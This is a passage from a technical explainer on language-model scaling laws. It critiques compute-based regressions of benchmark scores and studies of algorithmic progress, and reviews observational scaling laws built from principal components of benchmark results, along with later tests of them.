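| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51 |

Shared progress is thus worth a factor of 1.7 among the smaller models and 51 among the larger ones. Newer methods may help large models more. Attenuation may instead have flattened the slope for the larger models. Since later models tend to be larger, the period constants would then pick up some of the effect that the slope misses. The difference could also be due to chance, since the two period constants differ by only about one standard error.

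Developer factors are just as unstable. DeepSeek is estimated to be about half as efficient as Meta in the full sample, but the published coefficients for the major developers' larger models imply that it is about seven times as efficient.

### How much of the difference is due to compute

Mertens and colleagues also use Shapley values to estimate how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. When the factors overlap, the amount a factor adds to R² depends on the order in which the factors enter the regression, so Shapley values average that amount over the possible orders. Suppose that compute alone gives an R² of 0.40, developer alone gives 0.30, and both together give 0.50. Compute adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.30. The developer's share, calculated the same way, is 0.20.

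For all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation, the developer and period constants together account for about 21%, and the remaining 47% is in the residuals. For the major developers alone, the figures are 45%, 19% and 36%. Across the four samples, the developer constants account for 14% to 34% and the period constants for 3% to 10%. These shares depend on how much compute varies among the models. If every model used similar compute, its share would be close to zero, even if a tenfold increase in compute helped just as much as it does in these samples.

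The factor of 41 between models from the same developer comes from the residuals, which reflect specialization, luck and errors in the data as well as efficiency. Mertens and colleagues interpret the factor as a difference in efficiency, but if someone overestimates a model's compute tenfold, the model looks ten times less efficient than it is.

Their best-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They added up the terms of the equation separately for the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best model of the last, GPT-4.5. Compute's share of the total was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. However, these shares depend on where the count of compute begins. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the count begins at about 10^18 FLOP.

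| Starting point | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP | 93% | 95% |
| 10^18 FLOP | 77% | 88% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 52% | 81% |

The difference between the two models' scores doesn't have this problem, because the starting point cancels out. GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 higher in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute more than this whole gain to compute (+2.9), with +0.7 from shared progress, +0.3 from the change of developer and −1.3 from the models' residuals (the figures are rounded).

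This result depends on the figure of 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which is almost certainly too high. With that figure and a slope of 0.789, the gain due to compute is 0.789 × 3.7 = 2.92, or 117% of the total gain of 2.5. With 10^26.5 FLOP, which fits the cluster estimates, it is 0.789 × 2.6 = 2.05, or 82%. Using the slope for the larger half of the major developers' models lowers the percentage further. All four percentages are calculations from the published table.

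| Compute of GPT-4.5 | Slope of 0.789 | Slope of 0.467 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27.6 FLOP | 117% | 69% |
| 10^26.5 FLOP | 82% | 49% |

Compute is still the largest single contributor in every case. But with the lower slope and the lower compute figure, it accounts for only about half the gain. Shared progress and OpenAI's advantage over Meta together account for slightly more than the rest, which leaves a small negative residual. Refitting with the corrected compute figure would also change the coefficients somewhat.

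Compute matters less for smaller models. In January 2023, the smallest major-developer model by training compute with a corrected score of at least 15% was Google's Flan-UL2, at 10^23.1 FLOP. By the end of the sample it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used about a fiftieth as much, 10^21.4 FLOP. Shared progress added 0.7 in log-odds and the change of developer added 0.8, offsetting the 1.4 lost from lower compute. But Minitron's figure excludes the compute used to train the model it was derived from. With small developers included, the reduction is about 8,000-fold, but that comparison uses the single most efficient model out of hundreds, which is probably also the luckiest one or the one with the most underestimated compute.

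### The robustness checks

Mertens and colleagues got similar results when they used a lopsided S-shaped curve, a separate constant for each quarter instead of each of three long periods, or a smooth trend over months. Adding IBM, Mistral or Tencent to the major developers changed little. On the hardest problems in MATH, the estimate of shared progress rose from a factor of 7.5 to 11, and the estimated spread between models of the same developer rose from 41 to 186. When the team put back ten reasoning models, compute became less dominant at the frontier but was still the largest contributor.

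They also let the slope change over time. It was 0.642 in the first period, 0.128 higher in the second and 0.160 higher in the third. Neither increase was significant, but the standard error of the third-period increase is 0.193, so the data are compatible with a slope that fell slightly or one that nearly doubled.

The most important check leaves out the 16 models whose size and training data are estimates from LifeArchitect.AI. DeepSeek-V3 is then the best model of the last period, with a score of 73% and a compute figure of 10^25.8 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues attribute +1.5 of DeepSeek-V3's lead over Llama 2 70B to compute. Their table gives the total lead as 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, but this looks like a mistake. The scores of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 2 70B imply a lead of 1.84, and the parts listed in the table add up to 1.2.

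A bigger problem is that DeepSeek-V3's compute figure counts all 671 billion of its parameters, although it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 10^25.8 with all the parameters and 10^24.5 with only the active ones. At the same slope, the lower figure reduces compute's contribution to the lead of 1.84 from about 1.5 to about 0.5, or roughly a quarter of the lead. The check's main result therefore still depends on doubtful compute figures, even though the check removes one set of them.

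### Many entries, few base models

The 770 leaderboard entries that derive from 211 base models are not independent data. Versions of the same base model tend to score too high or too low together, because they inherit the same training data and errors. The hundredth fine-tuned copy of a Qwen model therefore adds very little information about the effect of compute.

If each base model has m versions, and the residuals of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the variance of the slope as 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent models. Here m averages 3.65 (770 entries from 211 base models). With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 2.3 times as large, so the 770 entries are equivalent to about 330 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to 211. The true loss of precision is larger, because the formula is for equal numbers of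 versions per base model, and people fine-tune a few popular base models far more than the rest.

Mertens and colleagues use clustered standard errors to allow for correlated residuals among models from the same developer. Ordinary standard errors are calculated as if each residual were independent of the others. To calculate clustered ones, statisticians multiply each model's residual by the difference between its compute and the average, add up these products for each developer, and then square the totals. If a developer's residuals all push the slope in the same direction, its total is large and so is the standard error.

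Clustering changes the margin of error but not the slope, so a base model with fifty versions still counts fifty times in the fit. Clustering by developer also treats two companies as independent even when both have fine-tuned the same base model. Only 122 of the 809 models belong to major developers, so many of the others are probably small developers' versions of base models from Meta or Alibaba. If so, the baseline group benefits from some of the major developers' better recipes, and the constants estimated for major developers are too low.

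The method also needs many clusters to work well, and the regression for the major developers' smaller models has only seven. The standard errors of the developer constants are hard to interpret. Each constant forces its developer's residuals to add up to zero, so the clustered formula leaves out the noise in that developer's scores and includes little besides the uncertainty from the slope. This probably explains why Microsoft's constant has a standard error of only 0.086. The constants for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI correspond to compute factors of about 9 to 13, but none differs significantly from zero.

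A simpler remedy is to limit the number of related models in the analysis. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 of its 231 models.

### What the constants leave in

The developer and period constants adjust only for differences between developers that persist over time and for improvements that all developers share. If families A and B come from the same developer and the same period, they have the same constants, and the slope is 0.8 again. If they come from different periods, the period constants correct the slope only if other developers improved by the same amount. If a developer improves faster than its competitors, the extra improvement stays in its residuals, and any part of it that rises with compute goes into the slope. Separate constants for each developer in each period would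 help, but Mertens and colleagues say they have too few models to study how developers' efficiency changed.

Training compute also rises with release date. If all the models of a period used the same compute, no regression could separate the benefit of newer methods from the benefit of more compute. In real datasets, the estimate of compute's effect relies on models that used unusually large or small amounts of compute for their date and developer, and these models may be unusual in other ways too.

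Controls can even make the remaining errors worse. Whitfill derives this for a regression with a date trend. In the notation used here, the fitted slope is

b + cov(x, h)/v

where x is log C, h is the hidden quality of the recipe apart from its date, measured in log-odds, and v is the variance of log C that remains after removing the date trend. Suppose that log C has a variance of 1 and its covariance with h is 0.1. If date explains none of the variation in compute, the slope is 0.1 too high. If date explains half of it, v is 0.5 and the slope is 0.2 too high.

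Controlling for developer and release date removes some of the true variance in log training compute (log C) but not the errors in the compute figures, so those errors shrink the slope further. If log C has a true variance of 1, errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 shrink the slope to 80% of its true value. If the controls remove half the true variance, the same errors shrink it to 0.5/0.75, or 67%. When the slope falls after analysts add controls, the cause may therefore be less confounding, more attenuation, or both.

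### Methods whose benefit grows with scale

A constant for each period also assumes that better methods raise scores by the same amount at every level of compute. Suppose an old recipe has a slope of 0.5, a new one has a slope of 0.7, and the lines cross at 10^21 FLOP. At 10^22 FLOP, the new recipe is ahead by 0.2, and the old one would need 10^(0.2/0.5), or 2.5 times, as much compute to match it. At 10^25 FLOP, the new recipe is ahead by 0.8, and the factor is 40. A regression with a single slope and a constant for each recipe would estimate a single advantage, which would depend on the sizes of the models in the sample.

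Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues faced this problem in the study that Whitfill criticizes, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann's group and let each model's effective parameters and training tokens grow exponentially with its publication date. Their data were losses on three standard collections of text. They concluded that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. From 2014 to 2023, this reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000. The compute used for training grew about a millionfold over the same period, so they attributed just under two-thirds of the progress to that growth.

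Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Mertens and colleagues found 7.5-fold progress over about 19 months, measured from the middle of their first period to the middle of their last, which is about 3.5-fold a year. These rates are similar even though the datasets are quite different, but the agreement could easily be luck. The factors of 1.7 and 51 for the major developers' smaller and larger models would give yearly rates of 1.4 and 11.

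Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their equation, including some in which the slope changes with time. These versions predicted held-out models nearly as well as the preferred version did, so the team could hardly tell from the data whether the line moves up or gets steeper over time. They warned that the factor of 22,000 does not account for this distinction, and that no pair of models in their data shows a gain even half as large.

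Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to look for the missing gains. They trained small models of up to 29 million parameters and changed one component at a time. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer, reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate factors.

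The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. To reach the same loss, the LSTM at first needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, rising to 29 times with a lower target loss and larger models. Extrapolating to about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage for a Transformer whose size follows Kaplan's advice. Following Hoffmann's advice instead multiplies the advantage by 3.7, and all the methods whose benefit doesn't depend on scale together multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain is 3,360-fold, and on a logarithmic scale 88% of it comes from the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale.

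On this account, most of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of inventions came from one invention, which helped more as developers bought more chips. The measured rate of progress then depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. The series' advantage over an ordinary Transformer doesn't grow, because they assume it is always twofold.

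Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the first author of the 2024 study, notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude. It also accepts Whitfill's criticism of the 2024 study. Published estimates of progress range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and the article's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Models also improved in the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which, according to the article, better data would explain more easily than methods that need scale.

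The argument continued through 2026. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach and colleagues understated the role of scale, because other studies find that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. Using an earlier version of the team's figures, it estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew historically, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replies that the distortion is small if a company compares its methods every year or so. In an example with invented numbers, compute triples in a year and the new methods appear to give a threefold gain, compared with a 2.5-fold gain when tested at the old scale.

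Davidson's argument applies less well to the best models on a cross-model plot, since compute grew more than a hundredfold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, even by the cluster estimates. But almost every model in the data of Mertens and colleagues is a Transformer, so the largest known gain from scale lies outside the period. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly identical slopes for an old-style and a modern Transformer, which supports using a single slope for all of them, but they tested only very small models.

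Data may matter more than architecture. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined seven model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven datasets from the same years, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. The newest dataset improved efficiency 12.0-fold and the newest recipe 3.7-fold. Together they improved it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, far less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two. The 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found was also much smaller than the product of its parts. If gains overlap like this in large models too, multiplying the compute factors for period and developer, as in the factor-of-460 example, exaggerates the combined advantage.

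### Recording the recipe instead

A developer constant shows that Microsoft's models did well for their compute, but it doesn't explain why, and it doesn't help with developers outside the sample. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) instead recorded details of the architecture and training data of 92 open base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. Where a developer had not fully described its data, they had the model generate text freely and classified the output as web text, code, books and so on. The estimated share of web text had a correlation of 0.92 with the documented share.

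They then predicted benchmark scores with decision trees, which divide the models into groups by questions such as whether more than 20% of the training data is code. One predictor's inputs were only the numbers of parameters and tokens, while the other's also included the recipe. They tested both on models excluded from the predictors' training data. The table compares each predictor's average error, in percentage points, with the error from always guessing the median score.

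| Benchmark | Median score | Scale only | Scale and recipe | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (predicting a missing word) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 19% |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| MMLU, five examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |

Including the recipe improved the predictions on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. On MMLU, scale reduced the error by about eight points, and the recipe reduced it by less than half a point more. At first sight, recipes hardly seem to matter.

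But the predictor based on scale may indirectly account for differences in recipes. All the Llama 2 models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, and many other families also use one token count for every size. If some members of a family are in the fitting data and others are in the test data, a decision tree can use the token count to identify the family and learn how good its recipe is. A log-linear formula with the same two inputs can't do this, and its error on MMLU is 8.4 points, compared with 4.0 for the predictor based on scale. Some of that difference may also come from the S shape of the scores.

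The improvement from adding the recipe may also be slightly overstated. Liu and colleagues chose features one at a time by how much each reduced the prediction error, so the larger predictor was unlikely to do worse than the smaller one. Their significance tests repeat the analysis with 50 random seeds, which shows that the improvement doesn't depend on how they divided the models, but not how it would change with 92 other models.

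The share of code in the training data had one of the clearest effects. Models trained on more code did better at programming but worse on language tasks, and 15–25% code seemed the best compromise. Liu and colleagues tested this by training models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures, and the results largely agreed. Without such a test, the pattern could have come from something else that code-heavy models have in common, such as when they were released, which was not one of the features.

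Decision trees also can't extrapolate. Beyond the largest model in the collection, their prediction stays flat however much compute a developer adds.

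## Predicting from shared capabilities instead of compute

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues predict scores without a description of each model's recipe. They don't need to know the model's training compute either. They run a model on a few standard benchmarks, reduce the results to three numbers that stand for its general capabilities, and use those numbers to predict its score on a harder task. They call the fitted equation an observational scaling law because it comes from observing existing models instead of training new ones.

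The method splits the usual equation for score against compute into two:

S = θ_f · log C + ν_f

logit(y) = β · S + α

S is the list of capabilities. The subscript f stands for the model's family, θ_f is how much the family's capabilities grow with ten times more compute, and ν_f is the level they start from. In the second equation, y is the score on the harder task, β is the set of weights on the capabilities, and α is a constant. Each task has its own weights, which are the same for every family.

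Substituting the first equation into the second gives logit(y) = (β · θ_f) · log C + (β · ν_f + α), which is an ordinary scaling law with a separate slope and intercept for each family. Families that follow different lines when plotted against compute should therefore fall on one shared curve when plotted against capabilities.

This prediction method makes the strong assumption that two models with the same capabilities will get the same score on the task, whichever families they belong to. A training recipe can then affect the score only by changing S. A developer who trains a model specifically for the harder task breaks this assumption.

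### Principal components

The capabilities come from principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize many correlated measurements with a few numbers. Suppose four models take a reading test and a mathematics test, and the average score on each is 50.

| Model | Reading | Mathematics | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 31 | −20 | 5 |
| B | 34 | 37 | −20 | −5 |
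| C | 66 | 63 | 20 | 5 |
| D | 58 | 69 | 20 | −5 |

The first component is 0.6 × (reading − 50) + 0.8 × (mathematics − 50). These weights capture as much of the variation between models as possible, given that their squares must add up to 1. The first component separates the two strong models from the two weak ones. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible and is uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are 0.8 and −0.6, so it is higher for models that are better at reading than is typical for their overall level. The variances of the two components are 400 and 25, so the first accounts for 400/425, or 94%, of the variation.

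Ruan and colleagues applied this to their 77 base models from 21 families, using eight benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, ARC, HellaSwag, HumanEval, Winogrande (common sense), XWinograd (several languages) and TruthfulQA. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together account for about 97%.

All eight benchmarks have positive weights in the first component, from 0.08 for TruthfulQA to 0.55 for GSM8K, so it is a kind of weighted average of the scores. The second component has positive weights for GSM8K and HumanEval and a large negative weight for HellaSwag. The team calls it reasoning, although a model can also score high on it by having an unusually low HellaSwag score. The third component mostly reflects programming ability, as measured by HumanEval.

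The first component is dominant partly because the models differ so much in size, from 70 million to 180 billion parameters. When a collection mixes very weak and very strong models, much of the variation in scores is between those two groups. The first component's share would probably be lower than 80% in a collection of similar models.

For each of twelve families, the team also fitted a straight line to the first component against log C. The R² was between 0.94 and 1.00, though some of these families have only three or four models. The slope was 0.52 for Llama 2 and 0.13 for OPT. Part of this fourfold difference comes from the benchmarks, not from how well the families use extra compute. The components are weighted sums of raw scores, not log-odds, and OPT's MMLU scores stay near chance level at every size. A family whose scores are on the flat part of a benchmark's S-curve will have a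 small slope however good its training recipe is.

The other components follow compute less consistently. With more compute, the second component rises in the Pythia family, falls in the Llama 2 family, and doesn't change in the Falcon family.

### Llama-2-equivalent compute

Once the components are known, ordinary regression finds the weights β and the constant α for the harder task. Because each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, the result can also be written directly in terms of those scores. One of the published formulas predicts accuracy on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, which means showing the model eight worked solutions so that it writes out its own steps before answering:

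P = 5.03 · MMLU + 2.04 · ARC − 0.10 · HellaSwag + 0.96 · Winogrande + 1.75 · TruthfulQA − 2.39 · XWinograd + 2.58 · HumanEval − 4.77

P is the predicted log-odds of a correct answer, and the scores are between 0 and 1. The team left GSM8K itself out of the predictors here.

P has no natural unit, so the team restates it as compute. Within the Llama 2 family, P rises with compute along the line

P = 2.04 · log(C/10^21) − 5.53

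Solving this equation for C with any other model's P gives the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to reach the same P. The team calls this the other model's Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs.

Qwen1.5-4B, for example, scores 0.565, 0.485, 0.716, 0.662, 0.473, 0.689 and 0.262 on the seven benchmarks, in the order of the formula. These scores give P = −0.52, which corresponds to an accuracy of 37%. The equivalent compute is 10^21 × 10^((−0.52 + 5.53)/2.04), or about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, five times what Alibaba used. The table applies the same formula to three more of the models that the first section compared at nearly equal compute.

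| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Predicted GSM8K accuracy | Llama-2-equivalent compute | Equivalent ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5.8 × 10^22 | 37% | 2.9 × 10^23 | 5.0 |
| OPT-66B | 7.1 × 10^22 | 6% | 2.3 × 10^22 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 7.2 × 10^22 | 16% | 8.1 × 10^22 | 1.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 16% | 8.0 × 10^22 | 1.0 |

These four models used almost the same amount of training compute, but their values on the new axis span more than a factor of ten.

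A model's equivalent compute depends on the task. For GSM8K without written-out steps, the weights are different, and Qwen1.5-4B has an equivalent compute of 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, only 2.4 times its actual compute.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. They calculated the components from only those 47 models, so the other 30 could not influence the fit. For comparison, they fitted a single S-shaped curve of score against training compute.

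Four of the tasks came from BIG-bench and had a reputation for being emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. On the two arithmetic tasks, many of the 47 weaker models already scored close to perfect. The team made these prediction tests harder by fitting only to models with up to a quarter of the usual compute limit and by removing GSM8K from the predictors.

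The table shows typical errors, in percentage points, on the stronger models (the square roots of the published mean squared errors). The last two columns come from updated charts that also include newer models.

| Task | Compute only | Three components | Compute only, updated | Three components, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Persian questions | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
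| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 13 | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 11 | 35 | 10 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 6 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 19 | 7 | 21 | 8 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought with voting | 19 | 7 | 21 | 8 |

The components roughly halve the error in the worst cases and cut it to less than a third in the best. They help with emergent tasks because the predictor scores keep changing where the target score does not. For example, Pythia's MMLU scores stay flat while its HellaSwag scores rise from 27% to 70%. Combining benchmarks can therefore distinguish weak models even when most of them fail the target task. This makes the jump easier to predict but does not explain it. It is also compatible with Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' finding that practice on the test task moves the jump to lower compute.

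The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because a single compute curve fitted to all model families is a weak baseline. A fit that uses compute plus a separate constant for each family would be a stronger one.

The results also depend on using three components. With one component, the error on three-digit subtraction is 60 points, more than twice the error with compute alone, and the error on word unscrambling is also higher than with compute alone. With four, the error for chain of thought on GSM8K rises from 7 to 17 points. The team chose three partly because it gave the best predictions in most of their experiments, so the errors in the third column are probably a little too low.

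The team also moved the dividing line between weaker and stronger models. Over the whole range of dividing lines, predictions from three components were more accurate than predictions from compute in seven of eight comparisons on the BIG-bench tasks. The exception was Persian questions with the models divided by compute, where the average error from three components was about twice that from compute alone.

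#### Chain-of-thought gains

Researchers who invent a prompting technique want to know whether it will still help better models. The team fitted one curve for GSM8K with direct answers and another with chain of thought, both to results from the weaker models. At 10^23 Llama-2-equivalent FLOP, the curves give 7% and 19%, a gain of 12 points. At 10^24, they give 18% and 64%, a gain of 46 points. Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over five chains of thought, adds only about 4 points at 10^23 and 11 at 10^24.

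The team reads the weights as a sign of which abilities matter for a technique, and concludes that general knowledge and programming matter most for chain of thought. This is risky because the benchmarks are so closely correlated that quite different weights can produce similar predictions. A single weight is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a developer improved that ability. For example, XWinograd has a weight of −2.39 in the published formula for chain of thought, which would imply that understanding more languages makes a model worse at arithmetic, but its weight is +0.89 in a chart in the same paper.

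#### Agents

The method also works for models whose compute is secret, as long as their benchmark scores are public. Ruan and colleagues used it to predict scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that require many actions in a row. They held out the best 10% of models and fitted the rest, which all scored more than ten points lower.

The typical error was 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 points on AgentBoard. These are good predictions, but the held-out group was only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. When the team held out a fifth of the AgentBench models instead, the fit somewhat underestimated the strong models. HumanEval had the largest weight on both benchmarks.

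#### The registered predictions

In May 2024, the team published the fitted formulas with their coefficients and promised to test them on future models. By September, it had tested them on 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B. This test is the paper's strongest evidence, because nobody could have chosen the number of components to suit these models.

Including the newer models hardly changed most of the errors, as the last column of the table shows. The error for direct answers on GSM8K rose from 3 to 5 points, and the team admits that this prediction was "a bit off". The compute-only curve had larger errors on every task.

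The registration fixed the relationship between one set of scores and another. Each new model still had to be run on the predictor benchmarks first, so the registration did not forecast how good the new models would be.

The team later fitted three harder benchmarks outside the registration. The typical error was 3 points on GPQA, 5 on the hardest MATH problems and 4 on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. Using compute alone, the errors were 5, 11 and 16 points, respectively. The team left out MMLU-Pro because predicting it from MMLU would have been too easy.

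### What the new axis can and cannot tell a developer

The horizontal axis now uses other benchmark scores, so errors in compute estimates can't affect the predictions. Differences between training recipes don't affect them either if they help the predictors and the target equally. The method also requires evaluating only a few models. The team found that 12 carefully chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, while randomly chosen ones did much worse. Extrapolating within one model family is less reliable. When the team tried this with Qwen1.5 on two tasks and OPT on two others, each family gave an accurate prediction for one task and a poor one for the other.

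However, the method no longer predicts how a model's score would change with more training compute. This is easy to miss because the axis is in Llama-2-equivalent compute, and ten times more of that means ten times more actual compute only for Llama 2. From Qwen1.5-4B to Qwen1.5-72B, actual compute grows 22.5-fold, but equivalent compute grows only about 8.7-fold by the formula for GSM8K with chain of thought. At that rate, ten times more actual compute gives a Qwen1.5 model about five times more equivalent compute, and raises its predicted log-odds by 1.4 instead of 2.0. Alibaba would need to fit a line to its own family to know this, and that line would be a scaling law for one family.

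The causal question now concerns θ_f, the effect of compute in the first equation. Estimating θ_f means dealing with the difficulties of comparing models within a family. Ruan and colleagues say that their laws are mainly for studying what happens after the main training stage and do not apply to planning that stage.

They name other limitations too. Models within a family may differ in how efficiently they use compute, which the equations ignore. Nearly all the tests used simple prompting, so it's still unclear how well the method works with fine-tuning or with heavy use of compute at answering time. The method also doesn't account for contamination.

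Contamination and practice can make a prediction succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose practice alone gives a model the 7.3-point advantage on MMLU that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured. In the formula for chain of thought, this adds 0.37 to the predicted log-odds, as if the model had 1.5 times more equivalent compute. If the developer prepared the model only for MMLU, the prediction for GSM8K will be visibly too high. But in that study the newer models were ahead on GSM8K too. When a developer prepares for both tests, both scores rise together and the prediction can be accurate, although neither score reflects a broader ability. Holding out stronger models doesn't reveal this, because the same developers prepared those too.

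### Later tests

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared the first component with three other predictors on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date, fitted each predictor to the older models and predicted the scores of the next group. They calculated the component without the benchmark being predicted. The typical error was 6.8 points with the first component, 8.0 with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena (a site where people compare two models' answers), 10.2 with training compute and 14.6 with release date.

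These errors apply to models that already have benchmark scores. Forecasting a future model's scores requires first predicting its capabilities from compute or release date. Pimpale and colleagues also tested this step, but only for the best models.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |
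| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |

When the prediction starts from compute, using the component reduces the error by only 1.4 points, and with so few frontier models, this could be noise. Most of the method's advantage over compute comes from knowing how the model scored on other tests.

The team also forecast agents' scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they predicted 54% with a simple setup and 87% with the best available one. They used release date and Elo because the compute of most leading models is unknown and not all of them have the necessary benchmark scores. The forecasts therefore don't test principal components, though they share the two-step idea with observational scaling laws. They also don't account for the extra compute that reasoning models use when answering.

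Pimpale and colleagues point out that a component built from benchmarks also stops rising once models reach the top of all the benchmarks in it. Forecasters then have to choose harder benchmarks as predictors and fit everything again.

#### Whether the first component is just size

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) objects that the first component is mostly a stand-in for model size and fits the chosen benchmarks too closely. Using a public leaderboard's results on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted the top fifth of its scores from the rest. The table gives the average squared error on a log-odds scale. In the structured model, which is Kearns's alternative, size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with an allowance for measurement error.

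| Predictor | Average error | Average without the hardest task to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 3.56 | 2.35 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Structured model | 1.16 | 0.89 |

The structured model did better than the components, but the difference is far from significant (p = 0.64). About two thirds of it comes from one task, and the rest from small gains scattered across others. The components beat the number of parameters on all 19 tasks, which makes it unlikely that they are only a stand-in for size. In Kearns's own analysis, the dominant factor shares less than half of its variation (about 47%) with the logarithm of model size.

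Kearns also found that the dominant factor split in two when the analysis used log-odds instead of raw scores. With raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. With log-odds, the two factors accounted for 41% and 37%, and the split occurred even when the statistical model left out size. At least in these data, the single dominant capability was partly a result of using raw scores.

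#### Reasoning models and agents in 2026

One component still explains most of the variation in benchmark scores in newer data. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a July 2026 leaderboard with 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of which test professional or agent work. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. The first component accounts for 79.4% of the variation, almost the same as in 2024. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

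Other results are less clear-cut. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributes 90% of the variance to the first component, but it used only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, possibly because few models had both scores. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data as theirs that found a second component, called "Claudiness". It describes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, as Anthropic's Claude models often are. Converting scores to log-odds raised the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 91.8% in Zhu's data, the opposite of its effect in Kearns's. The number of capabilities found evidently depends on the models, the benchmarks and the scale used for scores.

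Zhu also tested prediction, using each of the four work and agent benchmarks in turn as the target and the other eleven as predictors. Release date and scale alone explained 46% of the variation in the target. The average of the other benchmarks explained 77%, and three factors explained 81%. The small advantage of three factors was statistically clear with linear regression but reversed with decision trees, which fitted these benchmarks worse overall. So several capabilities may predict slightly better than one, even when a standard test finds only one factor.

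This supports the shared link between capabilities and tasks for current agents, but the other agent benchmarks stayed among the predictors, so the test doesn't show that exam scores alone are enough. Zhu also mixed weak and strong models in both the fitting and the test data, which makes prediction easier than in Ruan and colleagues' test, where the predicted models were stronger than any in the fit.

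Reasoning settings are a bigger problem for the first equation, which connects capabilities to compute. The setting changes a model's scores but not its training compute, so θ_f · log C + ν_f gives the same S for every setting. The second equation can still work, because a setting that raises the predictor scores may also raise the target score. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, leaving 89 configurations, the advantage of three factors was almost unchanged.

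## Models that give each family its own starting point

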